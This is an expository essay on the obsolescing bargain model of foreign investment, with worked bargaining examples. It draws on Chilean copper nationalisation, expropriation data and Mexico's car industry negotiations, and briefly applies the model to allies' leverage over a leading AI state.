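# The obsolescing bargain model and allies' bargaining power over a leading AI state

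## How foreign investors and host governments bargain

The obsolescing bargain model is a theory of how power shifts between a company that invests abroad and the host government. Raymond Vernon of Harvard University set it out in 1971 in *Sovereignty at Bay*, a book that grew out of a long Harvard project on large American companies and their foreign operations. He argued that the company gets its best terms before it has spent anything. Once it has invested, the government can reopen the deal and has growing reason to. Vernon was thinking of oil fields and mines, but any party that needs something from a stronger partner faces the question of whether to settle its terms before it commits or to commit first and bargain later.

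Foreign direct investment means owning enough of a business in another country to have a say in how it runs; official statistics usually count stakes of 10 percent or more. A company that digs a mine abroad can't sell it as quickly as someone with a few shares in a foreign mining company can sell those. A multinational is a firm that owns and runs operations in more than one country. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a slightly wider United Nations definition that includes firms that merely control facilities abroad. The host is the government of the country where the investment is located.

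A sunk cost is spending that the spender cannot get back by leaving or selling. A mining company can move its trucks to another country or sell them, but it cannot do this with a mine shaft. An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away from the deal. Bargaining power, or leverage, is a party's ability to move the terms in its favour. It increases when the party's own outside option improves and decreases when the other side's does.

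### Two minimums and the gap between them

Before Vernon, the economist Charles Kindleberger had described the relation between a multinational and a host country as a bilateral monopoly, in which one seller of an investment project faces one buyer. *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1979), a study of Mexico's talks with foreign car makers, calls this the classic formulation. Without the competition that sets prices in an ordinary market, the only limits on the terms are the minimums each side would accept before preferring no deal. In Kindleberger's typical case, these minimums are far apart, and both the company and the country get more than their own. Economic theory can locate the minimums, but where the terms fall between them depends on the two sides' relative strength, which Bennett and Sharpe say has to be explained by political science rather than economics.

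Invented figures make this easier to follow. Suppose a copper mine would yield $100 million a year after running costs. The company could make $40 million a year by putting the same money into a mine elsewhere, so it will not take less than 40. The host could get $20 million from a less capable firm, so it will not take less than 20. That leaves 40 to argue over. Write V for the total, c and h for the minimums of company and host, and s for the share of the disputed part that the company wins. The company then receives

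c + s(V − c − h)

and the host gets the rest. If they split the disputed part evenly, the company ends up with 60 and the host with 40.

Grosse and Behrman (1992), in *Theory in international business*, argue that a host government's bargaining strength depends on controlling either a market that foreign firms want to sell in or something they need for production, such as ore or cheap labour. The firm brings technology, managerial knowledge and access to buyers abroad, which the host could get elsewhere only at a much higher cost. Grosse and Behrman add that bargaining strength also depends on what each side has at stake. A government that has promised its voters jobs from a particular mine may be less able to give up the project than a firm that has twenty others.

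Resources also have no fixed value in bargaining. According to Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, an asset's value depends on how much the other side wants it and what alternatives they have, and power comes from being able to withhold it. A rich ore deposit gives a country less bargaining power when three of its neighbours have one too. Bennett and Sharpe similarly criticise the bargaining studies of their day, which tended to list what each party owned and treat the list as power. A government may have potential power that it cannot use, because its ministries disagree or because it badly needs the revenue this year.

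### Vernon's claim

Kindleberger's picture is a snapshot, and Vernon's contribution was to ask what happens to it over time.

Before the investment, the company can choose among several countries and has skills the host lacks, so the host offers it low taxes and other favours. Moran (1974), in *The Evolution of Concession Agreements in Underdeveloped Countries*, gives three reasons why these first contracts are so generous. The company has close to a monopoly on the skills needed to bring a large mine or oil field into production. Both sides discount the project's value heavily because it may fail. Finally, the host may know little about industry practice or international tax and accounting.

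Once the project succeeds, the risk that justified the generous terms is gone. In oil, the profit is often a windfall, as Hosman (2009) points out in *Dynamic Bargaining and the Prospects for Learning in the Petroleum Industry*. The host government sees large sums leaving the country under terms that were reasonable for a risky investment but now look unfair, and it asks for more. Governments have little reason to reopen the terms of a dry well, so they mainly revisit the contracts that paid off.

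The host government can now get more from the company, which has already invested and can no longer threaten to take its investment elsewhere. A grievance alone would not be enough. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets at this stage as hostages. In his last book, published in 1998, Vernon summed up the host's attitude after entry as "What have you done for me lately?" The government's new demands can range from higher taxes to expropriation, in which it takes the property outright. An obsolescing bargain is a deal whose terms one side reopens in this way after the other has sunk its costs.

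In the obsolescing bargain model, the investor is strongest before it commits, and the host gains power afterwards. It is easy to remember this the wrong way round, partly because the title of Vernon's 1971 book sounds like a warning that companies were overpowering states. Vernon came to regret the title, and *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes his later advice to young authors to avoid "a title that carries only half the message".

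### Two causes

A company's bargaining position can weaken because its costs are sunk or because the host government learns, and accounts of the model often do not distinguish between these causes. Hosman separates them, tracing the argument from sunk costs to Vernon and the argument from learning to Moran.

The hostage effect is the loss of bargaining power that comes from having assets fixed where the other side can tax, seize or regulate them. It lowers the minimum the company will accept. In the copper example, the company would refuse anything under 40 before it built the mine, because it could earn 40 elsewhere. Once the money is spent, pulling out would save only what the company could carry off and sell, worth perhaps 10 a year. With 10 in place of 40 in the formula and the same even split, the company's income drops from 60 to 45 and the host's rises from 40 to 55, even though the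 host has learned nothing and the mine is no more productive.

The learning effect is a party's loss of bargaining power as the other side learns to replace what that party supplies. Moran identified it by studying Chilean copper. A successful venture gives the host a reason to acquire the industry's skills, and Hosman lists the usual steps. The government studies what other producing countries have obtained, sets up a state company to watch over the foreign one, trains its own citizens to supervise and operate, and requires the investor to hire and buy locally. Each step weakens the investor's monopoly on knowledge. In the example, suppose a state company could eventually run the mine on its own and clear 50. That is less than the multinational manages, but it raises the host's minimum from 20 to 50. The multinational's minimum has already fallen to 10, so splitting the remaining 40 evenly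 leaves the multinational with 30 and the host with 70.

The company would not have accepted 30 at the start, but it stays because leaving would bring it only 10. If it had foreseen this, it might never have built the mine.

Either effect alone would have cost the company 15 in this example, but the two differ in timing and call for different defences. The hostage effect begins as soon as the money is spent, and a company can soften it by investing in stages, so that it always has a next instalment to withhold. The host's learning takes years, and the host may never catch up if the technology keeps advancing. Eden and Molot note that a firm able to supply a stream of new investments need not see its bargain decay at all. Such a firm may be hard to pressure even after investing a great deal in the country, because the host wants its future investments.

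Hosman, who applies Moran's theory to Kazakhstan's oil, also reports a standard objection to it, which is that companies learn too. After watching governments reopen contracts, they can write the next contract differently. Moran's theory assumes that only the host learns, and Hosman keeps that simplification because modelling both sides would have doubled the length of the analysis. Because it leaves out what companies learn, the learning effect as usually stated is an upper estimate of how much the host can gain.

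### What has to be true for the model to work

Vernon's reasoning depends on four assumptions, and much of the later argument about the model is about what happens when one of them fails.

Foreign investors and host governments have conflicting goals. In Eden's summary, Vernon expected this because a multinational pursues profit, works across borders and answers to shareholders, while a state has economic, social and political aims, has authority only inside its own territory and answers to citizens. The two sides conflict over how to divide the gains from the mine, but both are better off with it than without it, which is why there is a deal to reopen.

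The model includes only two parties, the company and the host government. It leaves out the company's home government, rival multinationals, local business and organised labour, any of which can change the result. Bennett and Sharpe add that who takes part also determines what is negotiated, and that studies of open disputes alone miss both the people who were excluded and the many matters on which company and government already agree.

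Vernon had in mind a foreign firm that extracts a developing country's natural resources and whose assets are very hard to move. Factories tend to be smaller and easier to move, and their know-how is harder to copy, so Eden and Molot expect both the hostage effect and the learning effect to be weaker in manufacturing.

Finally, nobody outside the deal can enforce it. If a court or a stronger power could hold the host to its original promise, sunk costs would not leave the company exposed. Without such an enforcer, only the host's own interest protects the investor. Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* starts from the tension between what a host might gain in the short term by seizing an investment and its long-term reason to stay on good terms with investors. That long-term reason protects investors more when the host still wants a lot from them.

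Later studies found that in some industries, including Mexico's car industry, the host government was strongest when foreign firms entered, and the firms gained power afterwards. The safer rule is therefore to ask at each point who has sunk costs and who can be replaced.

### Why this bears on AI

Governments allied with the United States now face a version of Vernon's question. American firms hold the leading AI models, and the United States has most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run them. Allies such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom provide money, sites for data centres, paying customers and parts of the chip supply chain. They can withdraw some of these quickly and others hardly at all. An ally that wants assured access to the best models, or a say in how American firms deploy them, has to decide whether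 to secure a promise before it commits these resources or rely on goodwill afterwards. *Stable Agreements*, a legal study of how to keep deals made before advanced AI in force after it arrives, surveys contractual tools that could preserve a plan's aims even when events have made its wording useless. But courts ordinarily enforce contracts, and an ally may find no court able to make Washington keep its promise.

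## Mines and the model's first evidence, 1955 to 1979

Vernon developed his model from mining and oil, where a company has to spend heavily before anyone knows whether a deposit is worth extracting. *Minerals, Multinationals, and Foreign investment in Latin America* (1977), a review article, quotes his remark in *Sovereignty at Bay* that once a project succeeds, the risk both sides see in it "drops precipitately", so the company's returns start to look too high.

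The gap between the return expected beforehand and the return seen afterwards can be very large. Suppose exploring a site costs K, the chance of finding a workable deposit is q, and investors want an average return of r. Each successful site then has to bring in

K(1 + r)/q

If a site costs $100 million to drill, has a one-in-four chance of success and must offer an expected return of 10 percent, a success has to bring in $440 million. The investor then shows a profit of 340 percent on the site that worked. The host government sees that site and has little reason to think about the three failures, which may be in other countries.

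The review article cautions that studying only old mines exaggerates the host's power, because old mines look safe once they have passed their dangerous phase, while the search for new ones may be getting riskier. In Peru's jungle, 29 oil companies had spent $531 million on about seventy wells by early 1977, with few successes, and people were already discussing new inducements to bring them back. A government can have a strong bargaining position with a company that has found oil but a weak one with the next company it wants to explore.

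### Chilean copper from 1955 to 1969

Chilean copper became the standard case for the model, largely through Moran's work. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran the big mines. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, reports that by the late 1950s taxes and fees from these mines made up over 80 percent of the Chilean government's foreign-currency revenue. The mines could not move, yet for years Chile had been unable to get the market price for its copper. Through the 1940s the United States paid 11.5 cents a pound, well below the London price, which reduced Chile's tax revenue. The companies' home government was thus helping to set the terms, a role that Vernon's model leaves out.

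In 1955 Chile replaced its flat 65 percent tax on the companies' profits with a sliding scale. The rate was 75 percent for a company whose output stayed below a benchmark, and it fell gradually to 50 percent for one that doubled its output. If profit rose in proportion to output, a company that made 100 before tax at the benchmark would have kept 35 under the old law and 25 under the new one. If it doubled its output, it would have made 200 and kept 100 under the new law. Chile therefore took 10 more in tax from existing production, but only 25 of the additional 100 in profit.

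So power did not pass steadily from the companies to the host. The 1955 law squeezed investment already sunk but eased the tax on new output, because Chile still needed the companies for that. Output at the three largest mines then rose steadily. In *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, Moran (1973) traces the law to Anaconda's argument that a good investment climate would bring in huge new sums. But Kennecott's officials told the Chilean Congress that they planned no substantial new investment, even with the incentives. In Moran's view, this hardened Chile's determination to take over El Teniente, Kennecott's mine, as soon as Chileans had the skills to run it.

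By the mid-1960s Chileans were arguing about who should own the mines. President Eduardo Frei, who took office in 1964, wanted the state to negotiate the purchase of a share in them. In 1967 his government bought 51 percent of El Teniente, the largest underground copper mine in the world, from Kennecott. Independent consultants valued the mine at $244 million, more than three times its book value of $72 million, and both sides agreed to raise the book value. Kennecott kept managing the mine and selling its copper, and lent the new joint company $80 million for a major expansion. Anaconda refused to sell and instead promised to raise its output by a third.

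Two years later Anaconda sold too. The copper price had risen by about half since 1964, and the Chilean left argued that the state would have captured the whole windfall if it had owned the mines. Anaconda sold 51 percent of its Chuquicamata and El Salvador mines, and a quarter of a new mine, Exótica, for $197 million. This was book value, whereas Kennecott had obtained an outside appraisal, and Anaconda accepted payment in bonds from a Chilean state company. A new tax also gave Chile 91 percent of the extra revenue from copper prices above 60 cents a pound. The companies signed all these agreements from a weak position. The magazine Resources wrote shortly after the later seizure that years of tax and exchange measures had plainly influenced the deals of 1967 and 1969.

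### The "excessive profits" ruling of 1971

Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had campaigned on nationalising the mines, became president in November 1970. His lawyers chose a constitutional amendment over an ordinary law because an amendment would automatically annul the contracts of the 1960s. Congress, including its conservatives, passed the amendment unanimously in July 1971, ending legal assurances that Kennecott had held for four years and Anaconda for two.

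The amendment promised compensation at an adjusted book value, but it let the president subtract "excessive profits" going back to 1955. Allende drew the line at 12 percent of book value a year. His officials had worked with 10 percent, and he hoped the higher figure would placate the companies and Washington. Leaving aside smaller adjustments, the rule was

compensation = book value − sum over the years of (profit − 12% of book value)

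If a mine's book value stayed constant and it earned exactly 18.25 percent in each of the sixteen years from 1955 to 1970, its owner would be owed nothing, because the extra 6.25 percent a year would add up to the mine's whole value. If the mine earned more, its owner would be in debt. Codelco, the state copper company, put Anaconda's average profit in Chile at 20.2 percent and Kennecott's at 34.8 percent.

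In October 1971 Chile's comptroller general announced that the El Teniente mine owed Chile $310.4 million, Chuquicamata $76.5 million and El Salvador $1.6 million. Only two new mines were due compensation: $10 million for Exótica, and $18.3 million for Andina, which belonged mostly to a third American company, Cerro.

Edwards finds serious faults in these calculations. The excessive profits charged to El Teniente came to $410 million, although Kennecott put its total income from the mine since 1955 at only $253 million. Codelco had measured Kennecott's recent profits against the old book value, ignoring the increase that both sides had agreed to in 1967. Correcting this and filling in some missing years lowers Kennecott's average annual profit rate in Codelco's figures from 59 percent to 32 percent. Edwards then recalculates compensation using better measures of the mines' worth and counting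 only profits above 14 percent as excessive. His estimates are between $30 million and $72 million for El Teniente, and between $44 million and $81 million for Chuquicamata. They are rough because Codelco's technical study has disappeared.

He also argues, much as Vernon did, that high returns can be payment for risk. An investor who might lose a mine has to earn more while holding it. Let p be the chance of seizure, β the share of the investment's value that the investor would get back, and r the return available in a safe country. The return R in the risky country then has to satisfy

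(1 + R)(1 − p(1 − β)) = 1 + r

Kennecott earned 11.6 percent worldwide. With a 10 percent chance of seizure and half the value returned, R comes to about 17.5 percent. (Edwards prints 22 percent, which does not follow from his formula.) Allende's rule would have treated more than five percentage points of that as excess, although they only compensated for the risk of a seizure that did happen. But Kennecott's corrected average of 32 percent was far higher, so Chile had some grounds for complaint unless the company thought seizure was much more likely than 10 percent.

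### How Kennecott and Anaconda protected themselves

Both companies lost their mines, but Moran judged that Kennecott had prepared much better. It had turned part of its stake into a loan, which Chile would owe no matter who owned the shares. The contract had the force of Chilean law, and the US government insured the debt. Kennecott also signed long-term sales contracts with customers in Europe and Asia, and raised money from foreign lenders against those contracts. A Chilean government that seized the mine would therefore have to deal with the US government, foreign banks and the buyers of its copper as well as Kennecott. Moran cautions that such financing is not cheap, and that moving risk onto customers and lenders does not reduce it.

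Anaconda had kept full ownership until 1969 and had no comparable group of outsiders with money at stake. According to Edwards, both companies held US government insurance against expropriation, but by December 1971 the insurer was taking a hard line with Anaconda.

Accounts of what Kennecott finally received differ because they refer to different payments. The 1971 ruling gave it nothing for its shares in El Teniente and left it in debt, but the loan was separate. Moran writes that Kennecott left with at least $93 million, made up of the $80 million plus interest. Chile announced in February 1972 that it would pay the company $84 million. Chile was then asking its foreign creditors to postpone payments on about $3 billion of debt, so it had reason not to default on one more loan.

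Chile settled with the companies over the seizure only in 1974, after Moran's article had appeared. General Augusto Pinochet had overthrown Allende in September 1973, and the new military government wanted good commercial relations with the United States. Kennecott settled for $68 million against a claim of $276 million, and Anaconda for $253 million against a claim of $325 million.

On those figures Anaconda recovered 78 percent of its claim and Kennecott 25 percent, so Kennecott's method does not appear to have worked better. The comparison is rough, since each company set its own claim and Kennecott's loan was a separate debt. Moran's argument is strongest for the loan, because Chile refused to pay for the shares but agreed to repay the debt. The network of creditors did not prevent the seizure, and it may never have been strong enough to. When Kennecott built it, people in Santiago expected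 the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, who might have yielded to some foreign pressure.

Chile's experience in running the mines partly supports the learning effect. Moran puts output in 1971 at about 712,000 tonnes, well short of the 1,054,000 planned under private management but 13 percent above the companies' best year. However, *Resources* reported that perhaps a third or more of the skilled supervisors had left, and that production costs at one large mine had more than doubled within nine months.

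### Counting expropriations

Chile was one of many developing countries that expropriated foreign firms in this period. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, counted expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, and other researchers later extended his list. He counted the forced sale or seizure of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year as a single act. Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* combines the lists up to 2006. The last four columns give each sector's share of the acts in percent.

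| Period | Acts | Mining and oil | Farming | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 136 | 28.0 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 37.5 |
| 1970–79 | 423 | 31.7 | 8.7 | 27.4 | 31.4 |
| 1980–89 | 17 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 1990–99 | 22 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| 2000–06 | 27 | 37.0 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 37.0 |

The number of acts tripled in the 1970s and then collapsed. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counts somewhat more acts, 598 by 1985, but finds the same collapse. Acts vary greatly in size, and Kennedy points out that nobody would equate a huge oil company in Peru with 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka.

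Values would be more useful than counts, but they are much less reliable. One estimate puts the foreign assets that developing countries nationalised between 1956 and 1972 at $10 billion, nearly a quarter of all foreign direct investment at the end of that period. The GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* calls complete figures virtually impossible to obtain, even for American investments.

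Bargains over oil could change quickly. The United Nations' *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1974) describes an agreement of October 1972 in which the major companies gave five producing states a 25 percent share of their concessions, rising to 51 percent in 1983. Kuwait's parliament was reluctant to ratify its version, and by January 1974 the government had a new agreement for 60 percent. Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia also got 60 percent that year. Governments also copied one another's terms. After Jamaica tied its bauxite levy to the price of finished aluminium in 1974, Guyana demanded the same formula.

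### Nationalism, prices and sunk costs

Many researchers doubt that sunk costs had much to do with the wave. Kennedy attributes it to nationalism. He finds that 28 governments, out of more than 300 in the 79 countries he studied, carried out 374 of the 598 acts. These governments seized firms in every major sector, and most were reacting against colonial rule or some other dependence on foreigners. Revolutionary Iran took over foreign companies in 1979 and 1980 even though the country had been unusually good at regulating them and had other ways to seek better terms.

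Nationalism is different from disorder. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor tried to reproduce an earlier finding that internal violence led to expropriation, but found that violence accounted for only about 6.5 percent of the variation across fifty countries. In August 1969, Zambia asked foreign copper companies for 51 percent of their shares. Eight months earlier, company officials had calmly discussed a hypothetical scheme of this kind at an economics club.

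The sector figures give the model mixed support. If sunk costs were the main cause, seizures should concentrate in mines, oil fields, plantations and utilities, which cannot move. In the 1970s these sectors made up about 45 percent of acts of expropriation. But banking and insurance, where foreign firms invest far less in fixed assets, accounted for 11.6 percent, close to the 12.3 percent for mining excluding oil. Nationalism better explains the seizure of banks, since a government that wants control of its economy will want control of credit.

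Mining and oil accounted for about a third of all acts of expropriation, which is not unusually high compared with their share of foreign investment. In seven countries that expropriated between 1990 and 2006, they made up 40 percent of American firms' investment. Their share of output was much smaller, only about 6 or 7 percent in the countries for which Hajzler has figures from a later period, but investment is the better comparison because a government can only expropriate foreign investment that is there. A fairer test would set aside the 28 governments that took everything and look at the sectors the others chose.

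Prices explain the timing better. In *Price or politics*, Duncan (2006) examined seven minerals in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002. He used a wider definition of expropriation that includes tax increases outside the original contract, and found 50 cases in 2,408 combinations of mineral, country and year. Boom years, when a mineral's real price was at least 150 percent of its long-run average, made up 7 percent of the observations but 34 percent of the expropriations. The chance of expropriation was 10.1 percent in a boom year and 1.5 percent otherwise. Australia and Canada showed a similar pattern, with a 9.3 percent chance in boom years and 1.3 percent otherwise, so it was not limited to poor or newly independent countries. Changes of government and constitutional crises made no measurable difference.

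Duncan's finding is closer to Vernon's reasoning than it first appears. Many contracts of the time relied on export taxes, so when prices rose, the companies' profits grew much faster than the host's revenue. A price boom, like a lucky find, makes old terms look unfair. Sunk costs explain why the company stays to face the new demand, but not when the demand comes, because a mine is equally hard to move whatever the price.

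Prices do not fully explain expropriation either. Duncan estimates that a country midway between autocracy and democracy, and not newly independent, had a 22 percent chance of expropriating in a boom year before 1980 and a 0.6 percent chance in one after 1980.

Kennedy lists Kobrin's four reasons for the decline in expropriations. By 1976 governments had already taken most of the mines and oil fields they cared about. Colonial memories were fading, and officials had become good enough at regulating foreign companies that they no longer needed to own them. Finally, debt and the oil shocks had left many countries short of foreign capital. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, extended the count of expropriations and agreed with Kobrin's reasons. Kennedy disputes the last reason because he thinks greater dependence on foreign money provokes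 seizures.

Only the shortage of capital implies that hosts had become weaker. A government that has already taken its mines, or can get what it wants through taxes and regulation, also drops out of Kobrin's count. The count leaves out tax increases, which made up 18 of Duncan's 50 cases, and would have left out Chile's 1955 law.

Some governments also repeated the cycle, as Venezuela did with its oil. Hajzler argues that investors can have good reason to return to such countries, because a government with a bad record can offer mineral rights cheaply enough to make up for the risk. Bolivia nationalised mining or oil companies in 1937, 1952, 1969 and 2006, and twice in between persuaded foreign investors to come back.

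## Car makers and computer firms, 1960 to 1990

Copper mining changed slowly enough for Chileans to learn the work from American companies and then run the mines themselves. Car makers and computer firms were harder to replace because they kept bringing out new products and did almost all their research at home, so a host country could learn to run a factory without learning to design its next product. According to a US government survey cited in Kobrin (1987), *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, American multinationals and their subsidiaries spent $260 million in 1982 on research for operations in developing countries and $37.6 billion on research for the parent companies, about 145 times as much.

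Vernon had already written that companies could recover their early advantages if an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient plants grew larger. Oil companies did so when drilling moved into deep water. Kobrin concluded that power shifts to the host only if its technical and managerial ability grows faster than the industry innovates.

The race is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a factory with the latest technology yields V, and the host could get h from the same market on its own. If the host's ability grows at a rate l each year and the industry's technology at a rate g, then after t years the host can match this fraction of what the foreign firm offers:

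(h/V) × ((1 + l)/(1 + g))^t

Suppose a host country's ability starts at 20 against the firm's 100 and grows by 10 percent a year. If the technology stands still, as it nearly does in an old mine, the host catches up in about 17 years. If the industry also improves by 10 percent a year, the host remains at a fifth of the firm's level indefinitely. If the industry improves by 15 percent a year, the host falls to 13 percent of the firm's level within ten years, even though its own ability has more than doubled. The learning effect therefore depends on how fast the host improves relative to the industry, and so does the position of countries that now rely on American AI models.

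### What Mexico asked of the car makers

When President Adolfo López Mateos took office in December 1958, Mexico's eleven car plants only assembled cars from imported kits. Buyers could choose from 44 makes and 117 models, though even in 1962 the market was only 65,000 cars and trucks. Ford, General Motors and Fábricas Auto-Mex, a Mexican company that assembled Chryslers, sold three-quarters of the cars. The new government wanted a full car industry, mainly for growth and jobs.

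Bennett and Sharpe reconstructed the negotiations from interviews with executives and officials. A committee led by Mexico's state development bank had studied the industry and visited other countries before it talked to the companies at length. It knew that Argentina had let in twenty-one manufacturers and Brazil eleven, so each manufacturer built too few cars to produce them cheaply. The committee's 1960 report set out what Mexico wanted.

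| Mexico's demand | Result by 1964 |
|---|---|
| At least 60 percent of each car, by cost, made in Mexico | Won |
| Car makers to machine engines and assemble cars, leaving other parts to local suppliers | Won, with later exceptions |
| No more than three to five car makers | Lost; the government approved ten |
| Fewer makes and models, fewer model changes, standard parts | Lost |
| Majority Mexican ownership of the car makers | Lost |

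The 60 percent rule was expensive for the companies, which would have to build far larger plants, develop new suppliers and give up the savings of long production runs at home. Yet they hardly resisted it, partly because Mexico had asked for less than Brazil and Argentina had. Each company also feared that a competitor would accept and take the market. Once Ford had let the government know that it would manufacture under the right conditions, the others followed, and eighteen firms applied.

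The same rivalry defeated the limit on the number of firms. Every car maker would have done better with fewer competitors, but none would accept being left out. The American firms had particular reason to worry, because the Mexican government wanted to reserve places for its own car company, for makers of small cars and for Mexican owners.

The car makers facing exclusion from Mexico turned to the US government. The US ambassador told the Mexican minister of industry that the State Department would look unfavourably on excluding them, and other officials heard that it would be a "not very friendly act". Nobody needed to specify a penalty, because Mexico had just refused to support trade sanctions against Cuba, and about $200 million of capital had left the country in 1960 and 1961.

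After Mexico's government turned down an application to make Nissan's Datsun cars, Japan threatened to buy less Mexican cotton. Cotton earned Mexico $196 million in 1963, over a fifth of its foreign currency, and about 70 percent of the exports went to Japan. Nissan got its approval in late 1964, two years after the legal deadline.

The government found it hard to refuse Mexican firms after letting in wholly foreign ones. Bennett and Sharpe attribute three of the ten approvals to political favouritism and perhaps bribes, and all three firms had closed by 1969. Officials hoped that competition would force out more of the others. But the multinationals could cover losses in Mexico with profits from elsewhere, and the government introduced production quotas to protect the weaker Mexican firms.

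### Power that Mexico did not use

Mexico had more bargaining power than these results suggest. Some officials, particularly in the Finance Ministry, knew that Japan's textile industry could not easily replace Mexico's long-fibred cotton, so the government might have called Japan's bluff. It could also have played one American firm against the other two, or admitted them all and insisted on fewer models and shared ownership in return. Bennett and Sharpe claim only that Mexico had these choices and did not try them, not that any would have worked.

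They attribute the failure to how the government was organised. The Finance Ministry had just lost control of import policy to the Ministry of Industry and Commerce, and the two were fighting over it. Technical staff in both ministries wanted a tougher line, but the ministers did not combine their powers. Cabinet ministers were also the most likely candidates for the next presidency. Confronting Ford and the US government would hurt a minister's chances immediately, while the harm from admitting too many firms would appear only years later. The president also sent word at crucial points to ease up on the foreign companies.

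Ford's manager in Mexico had supported the ministry's plans from the start and had his staff write a detailed proposal, as he had recently done in Argentina. He expected early cooperation to secure Ford a place and some influence over the policy.

The case also supports Bennett and Sharpe's criticism of studies that take the agenda as given. Mexican workers had no say in the talks, and Mexican business had little, although the state protected some of its interests by reserving parts manufacturing for local firms. Mexico's most important gain, the 60 percent rule, was never seriously in dispute.

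Bennett and Sharpe also examine why Mexico needed foreign car makers. The state's own vehicle company had already begun work on a medium truck that it designed itself, using some imported and some licensed components, and the truck did well. A plain Mexican car was probably feasible too. But the government relied on the support of middle-class buyers who wanted modern, American-style cars, and only the multinationals could supply those. Their technology gave them bargaining power because Mexico had decided it wanted that kind of car. A host country that can accept a simpler product improves its outside option without learning anything new, though it may have to resist pressure from its own voters.

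### Strongest at entry

In a consumer industry, the host country's main asset is its market, which it can withhold most easily before a firm has built anything there. Once the firm is established, its local suppliers, dealers and employees would suffer if it left, as would customers who need spare parts. The host also cannot credibly threaten to seize the factory as long as new models have to come from abroad. Bennett and Sharpe therefore concluded that power in such industries may shift towards the company over time, the reverse of what happens in mining.

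Their own evidence shows this happening even before the 1962 decree. Ford, General Motors and Auto-Mex, which had been assembling cars in Mexico since the 1920s and 1930s, warned the government that excluding them would make spare parts scarce, put dealers out of business and leave workers without jobs. Most of the newcomers could not make that threat. So "entry" has to mean the time when a firm first builds up local dependants, which the American companies had done decades before these talks.

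With an even split, the formula from the copper example gives the company

(V + c − h)/2

Sunk costs reduce c, the company's minimum, as they did at the mine. But local dependence reduces h, the host's minimum, which helps the company. Suppose a car plant yields 100 a year, the company could earn 40 elsewhere and the host could get 30 from another firm. The company then receives 55. Ten years later, part of the plant's cost is sunk, so c has fallen to 25. But h has fallen to zero, because the losses from closing the plant, in jobs and idle suppliers, would now cancel out what a replacement would bring in. The company now receives 62.5, because the host's minimum fell further than its own.

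Later events in Mexico mostly fit this account. Chrysler owned a third of Auto-Mex at the time of the decree and 99 percent by 1971. Several car makers got permission to cast their own engine blocks, and Volkswagen got permission to press its own body panels, although the decree had reserved this work for suppliers. Mexico could no longer choose how many firms it had, but it could still make new demands of them. Beck (2012), in *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990*, notes that at the end of the 1970s it got the foreign car makers to commit for the first time to exporting from the country.

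### Measuring bargaining success by ownership

A study of one industry in one country cannot show whether manufacturing in general differs from mining, so several researchers compared large numbers of subsidiaries. Most measured the result of each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the foreign parent owned, reasoning that companies usually wanted full ownership and host governments usually wanted local partners.

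Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that foreign ownership depended on how advanced the firm's technology was, how much it tried to make its products distinctive and how much of the subsidiary's output it exported to its own operations elsewhere. Competition from other multinationals also mattered, but the size of the investment did not appear to. This fits poorly with an explanation based on sunk costs, since a larger plant should give the host government more leverage over the firm. But Fagre and Wells add that many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules, where such leverage would hardly have mattered.

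Kobrin's test was larger, covering 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries. He started from 203 big American firms that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He removed oil and mining companies, conglomerates and heavy exporters such as aircraft makers, then surveyed the remaining firms that had factories in developing countries.

A raw ownership share can mislead, as Kobrin himself explains. Suppose a parent owns 60 percent. If it wanted 100 and the host wanted to hold it to 50, the host has done well. If it wanted 66 and the host wanted 40, the company has. Lecraw (1984), in *Bargaining Power, Ownership, and Profitability of Transnational Corporations in Developing Countries*, used a ratio that takes both aims into account:

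(actual share − host's aim)/(company's aim − actual share)

The ratio is 0.25 when the company aims to own 100 percent and the host wants it to own 50, and 3.3 when those aims are 66 and 40, although the company owns 60 percent in both cases. Lecraw estimated a company's aim from the highest share it held in any country, and a host's aim from the lowest share that any company held there. Kobrin could not make these estimates because many of his firms had too few subsidiaries and many of his countries had too few investors.

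He found that bargaining power did explain ownership, but he did not find the steady, built-in shift towards the host that earlier studies had found in mining and oil. Hosts might gain where the technology was mature and the factory did not depend heavily on the parent's plants in other countries. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across borders, the company's bargaining position would weaken very slowly and might even grow stronger. A government that seizes a plant making one component for a worldwide network may find no other buyer for that component.

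Brazil and Mexico supplied 189 of the 563 cases, but controlling for them separately left the findings largely unchanged. A more serious limitation is that Kobrin compared different subsidiaries rather than following the same ones over time, which is a weak way to test a theory about change. Beck reports that Kobrin called the results on this point largely inconclusive.

Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed the same firms over time. He distinguished the outcome of one negotiation (static success) from how much of its ownership a company kept over the years (dynamic success). The bargain did obsolesce in India, where foreign companies gave up part of their holdings in the fifteen years after a restrictive law. Some factors that explained how much a firm owned at a given time did not explain how much it kept, or affected it differently. According to Eden and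 colleagues, advanced technology and large investments both helped companies keep ownership. The result for large investments runs against the hostage effect. However, size is only a rough guide to how much of an investment is sunk, and the host may especially want to keep a big investor.

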